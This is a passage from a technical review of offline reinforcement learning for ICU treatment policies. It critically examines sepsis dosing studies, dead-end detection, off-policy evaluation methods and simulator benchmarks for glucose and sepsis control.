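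### Results on 20,912 hospital stays

The analysis of real data used 20,912 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The patient died within 90 days in 4,917 of these stays. The researchers trained on 80% of the stays and tested on 15%. They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes and is biased towards the clinicians' results.

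| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Pruned CQL, strictest setting | 66 ± 19 |
| Clinicians | 51.9 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), best setting | 51 ± 22 |
| CQL, best setting | 35 ± 21 |

The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting, so these values convert directly into mortality rates. The estimates imply that 17% of patients would die under pruned CQL, 24% under the clinicians and 32.5% under ordinary CQL. A reduction from 24% to 17% would be a very large effect for a change in dosing.

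Shirali and colleagues conclude that their method is superior, but their results don't establish this. The gap to the clinicians is 14 points, less than one standard error. The gaps to BCQ and CQL are 15 and 31 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of each of these differences is almost 30 points. The method nearly doubles the value of CQL, but this is weak evidence in its favor because CQL appears to be much worse than the clinicians.

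The standard errors also leave out an important source of uncertainty, which is how much the result would change with a different sample of patients. They come from ten training runs with different random seeds, so they measure only the variation due to chance in training. Roughly 3,100 test stays are enough to estimate the clinicians' average to within a few points, but the estimate of the learned policy's value depends mostly on the smaller number of stays in which doctors happened to treat patients as the policy would have.

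The researchers also sorted recorded decisions by their Q-values and compared mortality in the lowest and highest quarters. By this measure, CQL and pruned CQL both separated survivors from non-survivors about 10 percentage points better than BCQ. At one pruning strength, survival was below 30% among the stays with the lowest average Q-values and above 80% among those with the highest. This shows that low Q-values identify very ill patients, which they could do equally well if the dose recommendations were useless.

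### How much of current practice pruning forbids

The strictest setting leaves about four of the 25 doses, and these include the dose the clinician gave only 49% of the time. That is far more than the 16% expected from four doses picked at random, but the method still rules out about half of what doctors did. A more moderate setting kept the clinicians' choice 83% of the time. The description of pruning as mostly consistent with doctors' actions therefore fits the moderate setting, but the estimate of 66 comes from the strictest one.

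Pruning mainly removed extreme doses and combinations that Shirali and colleagues call incoherent, such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor. But that combination can make sense once fluids have stopped helping, as in the traditional treatment.

Unlike BCQ, pruning doesn't account for how often clinicians gave a treatment. A rare dose can escape pruning because lactate happened to fall in the few patients who received it, and only the CQL penalty works against this. The records also end in 2012, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis guidelines have changed since.

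### Later evidence on secondary rewards

Pruning is worthwhile only if mixing survival with secondary signals does harm, or if the algorithm learns too little from survival alone. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although neither tested pruning.

Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm to train a policy based on discharge summaries, one on survival alone, and one on a fixed mixture of SOFA, lactate and survival. For the last two, the gap between the doses patients received and those the policy recommended was about equally strongly linked to death, so by this measure the mixture neither helped nor hurt. Shirali and colleagues had found in an early version of their sepsis experiments that mixing the rewards made the policy worse.

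*medR* found a large advantage for secondary signals. On its value scale, where higher is better, the policy trained on survival alone scored −45.3, the one trained on a mixture −17.7 and the one trained on SOFA alone −13.1. But the scores come from a reward function written by a language model, and that function may favour policies trained on similar physiological signals. The paper also reports that the total SOFA reward over a stay was poorly related to mortality, so a high score may be weak evidence of better survival.

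*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) bases the reward on SOFA and sets a ceiling of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate, which removes the need to weigh one against the other. However, the ceiling allows lactate to rise from 2 to 8 mmol/L, even though the risk of death increases progressively with lactate.

### Detecting dead ends

Treatments can also be ruled out using deaths alone. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead end* as a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. The method looks for treatments that lead to dead ends and leaves the choice among the others to the doctor.

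It learns one Q-function, $Q_D$, with a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and another, $Q_R$, with a reward of +1 for recovery. Without discounting, $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the probability of death after treatment $a$ even if all later treatment is the best possible. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is secure, in their sense, if

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a).$$

A treatment that leads to death at least 80% of the time may therefore be used at most 20% of the time. The rule considers each treatment separately, so it would allow one with a 30% risk of death to be used 70% of the time even if another carried a risk of only 5%. The rule can also be impossible to follow for the sickest patients. If all 25 doses carry a 98% risk, each may be used at most 2% of the time, which adds up to 50% rather than the required 100%.

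In practice, the method gives a patient a red flag when the median $Q_D$ over all treatments is at most −0.25 and the median $Q_R$ is at most 0.75. Taken literally, the first threshold means a 25% risk of death, so death is far from unavoidable. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds to balance missed deaths against false alarms, and they warn against treating a flag as a true dead end.

They trained and tested the method on 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Forty-eight hours before death, it identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In the test group, these rates would correspond to about 8 patients who died and 5 who lived, because survivors were far more common. Twenty-four hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

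Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, looking at the period around each patient's first flag. The groups had looked similar until then, and in both, the method rated other treatments as safer than those the doctors gave. They suggest that some treatments may have contributed to patients' decline. Confounding could also explain the pattern, since doctors raise doses as patients deteriorate and some of the deaths followed withdrawal of life support. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

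Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes and averaging only the worst part of it. On 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, the area under the curve rose from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of survivors from non-survivors. Warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average, but they came earlier for survivors too.

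The focus on worst outcomes probably doesn't explain the better separation. Each stay scores either −1 or 0, so the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is minus ten times the probability of death, with a floor of −1. Using this average makes the alarm more sensitive without changing which patients rank as most at risk. Adding only the CQL penalty to the original method raised the area to 0.77, so more cautious training alone could achieve most of the improvement. The patients came from the same Boston hospital, so it is unclear how well the flags would work elsewhere.

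## Estimating a policy's effect from past records

The values quoted so far for learned policies are estimates of what would have happened if doctors had followed those policies, which they never saw. The simplest way to evaluate a policy is to find the patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends and see how those patients fared.

### Patients whose doctors happened to agree

Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, made this comparison for a policy that adjusts the intensity of herbal treatment for a chronic bowel inflammation. At the next visit, 70.0% of patients were in remission when doctors had chosen the intensity that the policy recommends, compared with 59.6% when doctors had chosen another. The researchers read the gap as a sign that the policy captures useful information, but they concede that the patients whose treatment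 matched the policy may just have been better managed anyway.

A gap like this can appear even if the treatment has no effect. Suppose 90% of 100 mildly ill patients recover and 40% of 100 severely ill patients do, whatever the dose. The policy favours low doses, which doctors tend to give to mild cases, so their treatment matches the policy for 80 of the mild patients and 30 of the severe ones. Of the 110 patients whose treatment matches the policy, 84 (76%) recover. Of the other 90, 46 (51%) recover. If doctors followed the policy for everyone, 65% of patients would recover, the same as now.

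The colitis study also estimated the policy's value with a model of the reward, which was the gain in remission status by the next visit. The learned policy scored 0.552 and the doctors 0.063, but always choosing the highest intensity scored 0.864. The learned policy scored lower than this partly because it was also designed to avoid burdensome treatment. A fair comparison would subtract that burden from every policy's score. The doctors scored almost the same as random choice (0.061). Either their choices of intensity were no better than chance, or the reward model leaves out what they were responding to.

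### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects an agreement analysis for recorded differences between patients. If doctors agree with the policy with probability $p$ for a given kind of patient, each patient of that kind whose doctor agreed gets a weight of $1/p$. In the example, the weights are 1.25 for mild patients and 3.33 for severe ones. The 72 mild and 12 severe recoveries then count as 90 and 40, which gives 130 out of 200, the correct 65%. If the records don't show who was severely ill, every patient gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 76%.

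When a policy gives treatments with certain probabilities, and decisions repeat, patient $i$'s weight is a product of ratios:

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{learned}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

With $G_i$ as the patient's total reward, the ordinary and weighted estimates are

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_iG_i,\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

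Suppose clinicians give a drug with probability 0.6 and the learned policy gives it with probability 0.9. The ratio is 1.5 each time a patient receives the drug, so a patient who receives it at ten decisions in a row has a weight of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. This weight is correct because clinicians would give the drug ten times in a row to only 0.6% of patients and the learned policy would do so for 35%, so each of these patients in the records has to count as 58.

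The trouble is how much then depends on that patient. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If four other patients each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is $61.7^2/(57.7^2+4)$, or about 1.1 patients. Suppose survival counts as +100 and death as −100. If the heavily weighted patient survived and the other four died, the weighted estimate is 87. If the outcomes were reversed, it would be −87. The ordinary estimate in the first case is 1,073, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

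Ordinary importance sampling is correct on average over many datasets, but its estimates can vary greatly from one dataset to another. Weighted importance sampling always stays within the range of observed outcomes, but it is biased towards the clinicians' results when the sample is small. With a single patient, for example, it returns that patient's outcome whatever policy is being evaluated.

Both forms need accurate estimates of the probability that clinicians chose each treatment, especially when that probability is small. If clinicians give a dose 4% of the time and the model estimates 2%, the weight is twice what it should be. Both forms also require that clinicians sometimes gave every treatment the policy uses and that there is no unmeasured confounding.

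### Estimates that rely on a model of outcomes

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. It learns a Q-function for the policy under evaluation, using the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{learned}}(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a'),$$

and then averages the predictions over patients' starting conditions. Unlike Q-learning, it takes an average over the next treatments instead of the maximum. If the next state is worth 80 with the drug and 60 without it, a policy that gives the drug 90% of the time has a target of 78.

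Long stays don't make this estimate unstable, as they do the importance weights. But where the policy chooses treatments that few patients received, the prediction is an extrapolation, and the output doesn't show this. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything in a patient's history that affects what happens next, and that the model used for the Q-function is flexible enough to represent the true function. Unmeasured confounding biases both this method and importance sampling.

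A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_i)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the predicted outcome under the learned policy and $\rho_i$ is the ratio of probabilities. Suppose the model predicts 70 for a patient under the policy and 75 for the treatment the patient actually received, but the outcome was 60. With a ratio of 1.5, the patient contributes $70+1.5\times(60-75)=47.5$. For repeated decisions, researchers apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end of the stay.

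The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, its estimate is correct if *either* the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices or the outcome model is right. When both are somewhat wrong, as is likely with hospital records, the estimate can be wrong even in large samples.

### How a limit on the policy affects its own evaluation

Keeping a policy close to the clinicians' makes it much easier to evaluate. In the ten-decision example, 1,000 patients give an effective sample of about 41 when the learned policy treats with probability 0.9. If a constraint limits that probability to 0.7, the effective sample is about 665. For stays of 20 decisions, the effective sample would fall to about 440 with the constraint and fewer than two without it.

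A policy that stays close to the clinicians' will also have results close to theirs, good or bad. Suppose it changes treatment for only 5% of patients and raises their mortality by ten percentage points. Overall mortality rises by half a point, which is too little for most of the studies here to detect. The policy then looks as safe as current care, with a narrow interval, because 95% of the patients in the estimate would be treated as they are now. Researchers should therefore also report results for the patients whose treatment would change, as Lee and colleagues did in the diuretic study.

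Choosing how strict to make the limits by comparing estimated values brings back the problem of the rarely used dose. Looser limits produce noisier estimates, so the highest estimate often comes from a loose setting that scored well by chance. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ in relative sparsity can fail in the same way, because a setting qualifies when its *estimated* value reaches the minimum.

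Sun and Tang trained batch-constrained policies for sepsis with eight thresholds and five random seeds. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, so the clinicians' average of 94.09 is the percentage of patients who survived. On the data used to choose between policies, the estimates came close to 100 wherever the effective sample was small, which, taken literally, would mean that almost no patients died.

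They dealt with this by requiring a minimum effective sample size before choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. This is sensible, but they set the minimum by hand, and any minimum favours policies that resemble the clinicians'. The estimates also remained optimistic. The curves they used to select the nearest-neighbour policies all lay above the clinicians' average, but on new patients, the importance sampling estimates for 6 of the 16 selected policies fell below it.

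### How long a decision step should last

In that study, Sun and Tang examined whether the usual four-hour step is a good choice for sepsis by using the same patients and methods with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. An 80-hour stay contains 80 decisions with one-hour steps and 20 with four-hour steps. Shorter steps therefore capture the patient's changes more closely, but each weight becomes a product of many more ratios. To keep the weights from growing too large, they capped each one at $1.438^{H}$ for a stay of $H$ steps, which would cut the weight of 58 in the earlier example to 38.

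The table shows the nearest-neighbour policies, each tested on about 2,760 stays divided into steps of the same length as in its training.

| Step | Weighted importance sampling (95% interval) | Effective sample | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) | 81 | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 | 95.3 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) | 306 | 96.7 |

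The two estimators rank the policies in nearly opposite orders. Importance sampling ranks the one-hour policy first and the eight-hour policy last, and fitted Q-evaluation does the opposite.

Because each row uses differently prepared data, Sun and Tang also tested every policy at every step length. For example, they repeated a four-hour policy's dose in each of the four hours, and assumed that a one-hour policy's first choice would stay in place for four hours. On one-hour data, the one-hour and two-hour policies scored 95.8 and 96.3, compared with 93.3 for the eight-hour policy. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but with an effective sample size of only 26. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9.

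Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 16 importance-sampling intervals for these policies, only one lies entirely above the clinicians' average, by 0.03 points. The study does show that step length can change which policy appears best.

Its results also give reason to be cautious about fitted Q-evaluation. The method's intervals are only a few tenths of a point wide, and 10 of the 16 don't contain their own central estimate.

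### What a narrow interval leaves out

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) presents a sepsis policy that uses clinical notes and the timing of measurements, since staff measure sicker patients more often. On MIMIC-III, fitted Q-evaluation estimated the policy's value at 0.679 (95% interval 0.673 to 0.686), compared with 0.528 (0.520 to 0.536) for clinicians. The intervals do not overlap, so the policy appears clearly better.

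The second figure, the estimate for clinicians, is too low. Survival earned +1 and death −1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step over at most 18 steps, and 13.2% of the 15,415 patients died. Even if every survivor stayed for all 18 steps and every death came at the first, the clinicians' average would still be about 0.60. The estimate is therefore at least 0.07 too low, roughly nine times the margin its interval allows. The baseline appears to be a model trained to imitate clinicians, not the clinicians' recorded results, which may explain part of the error. The clinicians' actual average could have been as high as 0.679, so the comparison doesn't show that the policy would improve on the care patients received.

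The intervals come from a bootstrap, which resamples the patients, and they are suspiciously narrow. If doctors had treated all 15,415 patients under the policy and the researchers had averaged their survival outcomes, the margin would be about ±0.01. The published margin is smaller, probably because the bootstrap averages the Q-function's predictions, which vary less than real outcomes do.

Such an interval measures how much the average prediction depends on which patients are in the sample. The standard errors for pruned Q-learning left out this variation. The interval doesn't include error in fitting the Q-function unless the researchers refit the function to each new sample. It also omits any bias from choosing a model by its estimated value, which may be present here because Liang and colleagues list fitted Q-evaluation on validation data among their training settings. It doesn't account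 for unmeasured confounding either, which they say could come from spoken communication or bedside assessments.

The same study tested a version of the policy with a limit on breaches of sepsis guidelines. Breaches fell from 13.1% to 5.3% of decisions, below the clinicians' 7.9%, and the policy's estimated value fell by 0.017. The error in the clinicians' estimated value is about four times that decrease, so the true decrease could be much larger, or zero.

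### Rules that no doctor would follow

Critics have warned about weak evaluation for years. Sun and Tang cite 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues for the principle that a policy must not extrapolate to treatments the records don't contain. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) went further and called for a reassessment of the whole approach. They objected that studies use inconsistent measures, define rewards differently, and rarely compare their policies with trivial rules or with models that imitate doctors.

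Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, gives the fuller version of this critique. It contains 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, covering ten policies, nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients. Five of the policies ignore the patient's condition completely. A trustworthy estimator should rank them below the doctors. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the results were:

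| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (recorded average) | 61.54 | – |
| Never give either drug | 84.29 | −0.91 |
| Always give the maximum | −90.47 | −0.38 |
| Nothing or the maximum, at random | 84.29 | −0.68 |
| Any dose, with equal probability | 86.00 | −0.58 |
| Any dose, at its overall frequency | 86.87 | −0.50 |

Four of the five rules have higher estimated values than the doctors under importance sampling. Two quite different rules have the same estimate, 84.29. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is exactly the return for one patient who survives to the eighteenth step ($100\times0.99^{17}$), and the estimate of 86.87 is the return for one who survives to the fifteenth. Each of these estimates probably comes from a single survivor, or from a few with stays of equal length.

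The doubly robust estimates are no better. All five rules score within a point of zero, so the estimates barely distinguish withholding treatment from giving everyone the maximum dose. Luo attributes this to errors in both underlying models. The model of clinicians' behaviour was least accurate for unlikely treatments, which receive the largest weights, and the outcome model made its largest errors around the final reward.

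Calibrating the clinician model moved more of its predicted probabilities close to zero, which made the largest weights larger, even though calibration should help in principle. A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about the few probabilities that most affect the estimate.

Luo is more hopeful about particular groups of patients. Among those whose risk score fell fastest, conservative Q-learning did better than an imitation model on nearly every measure. But this grouping uses what happened to patients during treatment, which a doctor can't know in advance and which the treatment may have affected. With 12 groups, some good results would also appear by chance. Luo suggests that future work group patients by their initial condition, which would avoid the first problem.

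A later chapter applies the check to insulin in intensive care. Luo trained four models of the clinicians' dosing that were almost equally accurate. The estimated value of never giving insulin ranged from 37 to 75 depending on which model's probabilities were used, on a scale where clinicians scored 96. All four estimates pass the check because they fall below the clinicians' score, but a range that wide could easily hide a real difference between two policies.

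Luo's remedy is to pool the four models and cap the weights, which gives an estimate of 21.6 for the same rule, with an interval from 3.9 to 39.7. It also gives −26.3 for always using the maximum dose, although the lowest possible value is zero. A weighted average of non-negative rewards can't be negative however the weights are capped, so the calculation needs checking, although Luo accepts the result as a cautious side effect of the cap.

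### A sounder procedure

These failures suggest a procedure that would catch many of them:

1. Divide the patients, not their individual decisions, into three groups. Use one to learn policies, one to choose the strictness, and the last only once, for the final estimate.
2. Before opening the last group, fix the estimator, the candidate settings and the smallest acceptable effective sample.
3. Report the effective sample alongside every value, both overall and for the patients whose treatment would change.
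4. Use at least two estimators that can fail for different reasons, such as weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. If they disagree about which policy is better, treat the matter as unsettled.
5. Put the clinician policy, an imitation model and several trivial rules through the same estimators. The clinicians' estimate should match their recorded average, and rules that ignore the patient should not beat it.
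6. Calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to cancel the result.

Passing the fifth step doesn't prove that an estimator is accurate. The estimator may correctly rate a policy of never treating sepsis as poor and still be wrong about the effect of a small change in dose. Researchers can measure the error directly only when they know a policy's true value, which in practice requires a simulator. *EpiCare* (2024), a benchmark of simulated care, tests five common estimators this way.

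A single decision can illustrate the last step. Suppose 100 of 200 similar patients received a treatment, and 80 of those 100 survived. The estimate for treating everyone is then 80%, compared with 75% under current care. Suppose also that some unrecorded fact could have doubled or halved a patient's odds of treatment. Any one patient's true probability of treatment could then be from one third to two thirds, and the weight from 1.5 to 3. If all the survivors had the lowest weight and all those who died had the highest, survival under the policy would be 67%. In the opposite case, it would be 89%.

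The apparent gain of five points disappears once the hidden fact can change the odds by a factor of 1.33. Doctors can then judge whether something they see at the bedside, such as a patient's colour or a family's wishes, could have influenced their decisions that much. In intensive care, it often could have. When decisions are repeated, the hidden fact can affect each one, so the range of possible results widens quickly and may include almost any result for a stay of 18 decisions.

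## Testing policies on simulated patients

A patient simulator is a program that calculates how a patient's condition changes after each treatment. Researchers can let a simulated clinician treat thousands of simulated patients, learn a policy from the resulting records and estimate its value offline, as they would with hospital data. They can then run the policy on simulated patients to measure the estimate's error. They can also repeat the experiment without the safety constraint to measure the constraint's effect.

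### Learning with and without a constraint

The benchmark *EpiCare* simulates invented diseases. Each patient is in a hidden disease state, and the policy is given only the symptoms. At each step it chooses one of 16 treatments, and its reward depends on symptoms, treatment costs and remission. The table shows the average total reward on one of the eight diseases for policies trained on three kinds of records. The deep Q-network (DQN) uses Q-learning with a neural network and no constraint. TD3-BC maximises an estimated value but adds a penalty for departing from the recorded treatments.

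| Source of the records | Imitation | DQN | Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | TD3-BC | Conservative Q-learning (CQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated randomised trial | 24.4 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 71.3 | 79.4 |
| Simulated clinicians | 41.5 | −59.6 | 42.6 | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Policy trained by trial and error | 66.7 | −32.6 | 68.7 | 9.6 | 63.9 |

CQL beats the unconstrained DQN by only 2.4 points when both are trained on the trial's records, but by 114 points when they are trained on the clinicians' records. The trial assigned treatments partly at random, so its records cover many combinations of symptoms and treatment. The clinicians kept choosing the treatment that seemed best, so DQN had little data to correct its overestimates of the others. Hospital records are more like the clinicians' records, so the 114-point gap is the clearest evidence here that a constraint can prevent serious harm.

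Even with the constraint, only CQL and TD3-BC outperformed the clinicians whose records they learned from. The clinicians' score must therefore lie between 42.6 and 49.5, so CQL improved on it by roughly 5 to 12 points. When the records came from the policy trained by trial and error, imitating that policy worked slightly better than CQL. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found CQL the strongest offline method on this benchmark, and warns that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically beat imitation.

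With trial records from all eight diseases, DQN earned more reward than IQL but caused more adverse events, which occur when symptoms become extreme. DQN, IQL and CQL all caused fewer adverse events than the simulated clinicians.

These results required 131,072 simulated patients per disease, whereas the largest real trial of this type had 2,876. In tests with less randomised data, DQN, the unconstrained method, needed the fewest patients to outperform the clinicians (2,048). With fewer than 256, it did worse than random treatment.

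*EpiCare* also shows how wrong offline estimates can be. Weighted importance sampling typically missed CQL's true reward by 10.7 points, and the other four estimators missed it by 38 to 106. For imitation, the errors were 2 to 12 points. The estimators used data from 131,072 further patients from the randomised trial, far more than a typical clinical trial enrols. They were accurate mainly for policies that seldom departed from the treatments in the records.

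### Too much caution with insulin

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tested three constrained methods on the 30 virtual patients of the UVA/Padova simulator. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this model of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal studies. Each policy adjusted one patient's background insulin after learning from 208 days of that patient's records. The records came from a standard pump controller that the researchers had tuned to the patient, with some random variation in its doses.

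| Method | Time in healthy glucose range | Time with low glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 61.6% | 0.4% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% |

TD3-BC gave patients about 53 more minutes a day in the healthy range, with no increase in low glucose. BCQ slightly increased time in range but more than doubled time with low glucose. CQL almost eliminated low glucose but left patients with high glucose 44% of the time, compared with 38% under the controller. The published rewards don't show whether this trade-off was worthwhile. CQL's reward is better than the controller's overall but worse in each of three equally large age groups, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

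CQL might have done better with different settings. Emerson and colleagues kept the settings from the original publications because tuning them would have meant trying policies on patients. This limitation is realistic, since a hospital would face the same problem.

The study tested an algorithm that learned by trial and error in the simulator, and 13.3% of its test runs ended with glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. None of the offline policies' runs did. The constraint may not explain the whole gap, because the algorithms differed in other ways too and the study included no unconstrained offline method for comparison.

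The quality of the records mattered more than the choice between BCQ and TD3-BC. When Emerson and colleagues generated the records with a poorly tuned controller, TD3-BC improved on that controller by 3.9 percentage points of time in range. But its patients spent 13.2 points less time in range, and 8.1 points more time with low glucose, than when it learned from the best controller. Time in range also fell by 7.3 points when the researchers filled missing glucose readings with the target value, which the algorithm couldn't distinguish from a real, healthy reading.

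### Records that reverse cause and effect

Sun and Tang could compare time-step lengths for sepsis only through offline estimates. Frost and colleagues used the diabetes simulator to measure how regular time steps affect a policy's actual results. This matters for most of the field, because 43 of the 50 studies Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their records into regular intervals.

Suppose a patient's glucose is normal until 9:00 and reaches 15 mmol/L at 9:10, so a nurse raises the insulin rate at 9:24. With four-hour intervals, both events fall between 8:00 and 12:00. Researchers usually pair each interval's dose with the previous interval's measurements to avoid using information from after a decision. The higher dose then appears to follow normal glucose and to cause the spike that prompted it.

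Frost and colleagues looked for this error in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised insulin after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped it after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Resampling reversed the order of more than 70% of these pairs. Shortening the intervals does not solve the problem, because two events 14 minutes apart have a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour interval and a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour interval. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

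For the simulated trial, they divided the 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children in each group. A policy that had learned by trial and error played the clinician. The researchers deliberately stopped its training at 70% to 80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. It set an insulin rate and kept it for a random period of between 10 minutes and two hours. They then prepared four versions of its records:

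- unprocessed, with the real time between decisions;
- 10-minute steps, so that a rate held for an hour counts as six separate decisions;
- two-hour averages;
- four-hour averages.

They trained imitation learning, IQL and CQL 50 times each on every version, then ran every policy on 30 simulated stays per test patient, each lasting up to 48 hours. The reward depended on glucose, with a heavy penalty if it fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

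With unprocessed records, CQL and IQL clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Their results worsened progressively with 10-minute steps, two-hour averages, and four-hour averages. Every policy trained on four-hour averages did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on unprocessed records. After resampling, only IQL with 10-minute steps outperformed the clinician, and it did so modestly. Imitation also did worse with averaged records, and almost all its simulated stays ended early because glucose had become dangerously high or low.

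The 10-minute version contains no averages, so its weakness has a different cause. A policy trained on it learns to choose doses as if each could be corrected after 10 minutes, but the dose may continue for two hours. These policies did worse than expected even when they could change the dose every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that making twelve decisions every two hours, instead of one, gives small errors more chances to accumulate.

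Offline evaluation didn't reveal the damage from averaging. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate for CQL and IQL policies trained on unprocessed or 10-minute records. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour averages, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Evaluating on new patients did not help, because the researchers had averaged their records in the same way. A hospital that followed this common procedure could start a trial of a policy that performed worse than its doctors.

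CQL can't correct such errors because, like other conservative algorithms, it favours combinations of condition and treatment that appear often in the records. If resampling turns "high glucose, more insulin" into "normal glucose, more insulin", CQL treats a dangerous dose as common practice.

The size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain. Frost and colleagues tested every policy with decisions every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, but never every four hours. Part of the loss may therefore come from using four-hour policies at shorter intervals. Real decisions also aren't randomly timed, since doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The researchers recommend keeping the original times and using algorithms that account for the time between decisions.

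### Sepsis patients built from hospital records

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built 770 simulated sepsis patients, each from one person's record in MIMIC-III. A patient model combines simple equations for six measurements with a neural network that corrects them to match the record. The equation for lactate is

$$\frac{d\,\text{Lac}}{dt}=k_7\,\text{Vaso}+k_8\,h(\text{SpO}_2)-k_9\,[\text{Lac}]^+-k_{10}\,\text{Fluid}.$$

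Vasopressors and low oxygen saturation raise lactate, while intravenous fluid and the body's own clearance lower it. The constants $k$ differ between patients. The policy sets inspired oxygen, vasopressor and fluid 20 times over 96 hours. It loses reward for a high SOFA score and for vasopressor use. The benchmark counts a patient as unsafe while lactate is 4 mmol/L or higher.

The offline comparison used DQN, CQL and guarded CQL, which adds a penalty for unfamiliar combinations of condition and treatment. The guard is cruder than the density estimate of Yan and colleagues because it measures only the distance from the centre of the data, so it can miss a treatment that nobody received if that treatment lies between two common ones. Each cell shows the final SOFA score, where lower is better, and the share of time with safe lactate, averaged over 10 test patients.

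| Records used for training | DQN | CQL | Guarded CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test patient's own | 7.81; 83.7% | 6.55; 99.0% | 5.82; 99.9% |
| Ten similar patients | 7.74; 89.1% | 7.57; 87.3% | 7.00; 89.7% |
| 100 other patients | 9.34; 78.8% | 6.98; 84.1% | 7.06; 89.6% |

The bottom row is closest to what a hospital could do. A hospital wouldn't have a new patient's full record when treatment begins, and Wang and colleagues also needed full records to decide which patients were similar. There, CQL lowers the final SOFA score by 2.4 points compared with DQN and adds about five hours with lactate in the safe range. The guard adds another five hours and leaves SOFA almost unchanged.

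When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 training and 15 test patients, CQL again outperformed DQN, but the guard no longer improved safety. Safe time was 69% for DQN, 80% for CQL and 75% for guarded CQL. Safe time varied greatly between patients, so differences of about five points could easily be due to chance.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues applied Lagrangian limits on harm to policies that learned by trial and error in the simulator. They added the limits to two standard algorithms, Schulman and colleagues' trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The results below are for 70 test patients, with decisions at fixed intervals.

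| Algorithm and training | Hours with unsafe lactate, without limit → with limit | Final SOFA, without limit → with limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, on the test patient's model | 8.6 → 2.2 | 5.32 → 5.35 |
| TRPO, on the test patient's model | 6.5 → 2.4 | 5.55 → 5.63 |
| PPO, on a model of other patients | 10.0 → 8.9 | 8.05 → 7.65 |
| TRPO, on a model of other patients | 8.5 → 10.4 | 7.48 → 7.34 |

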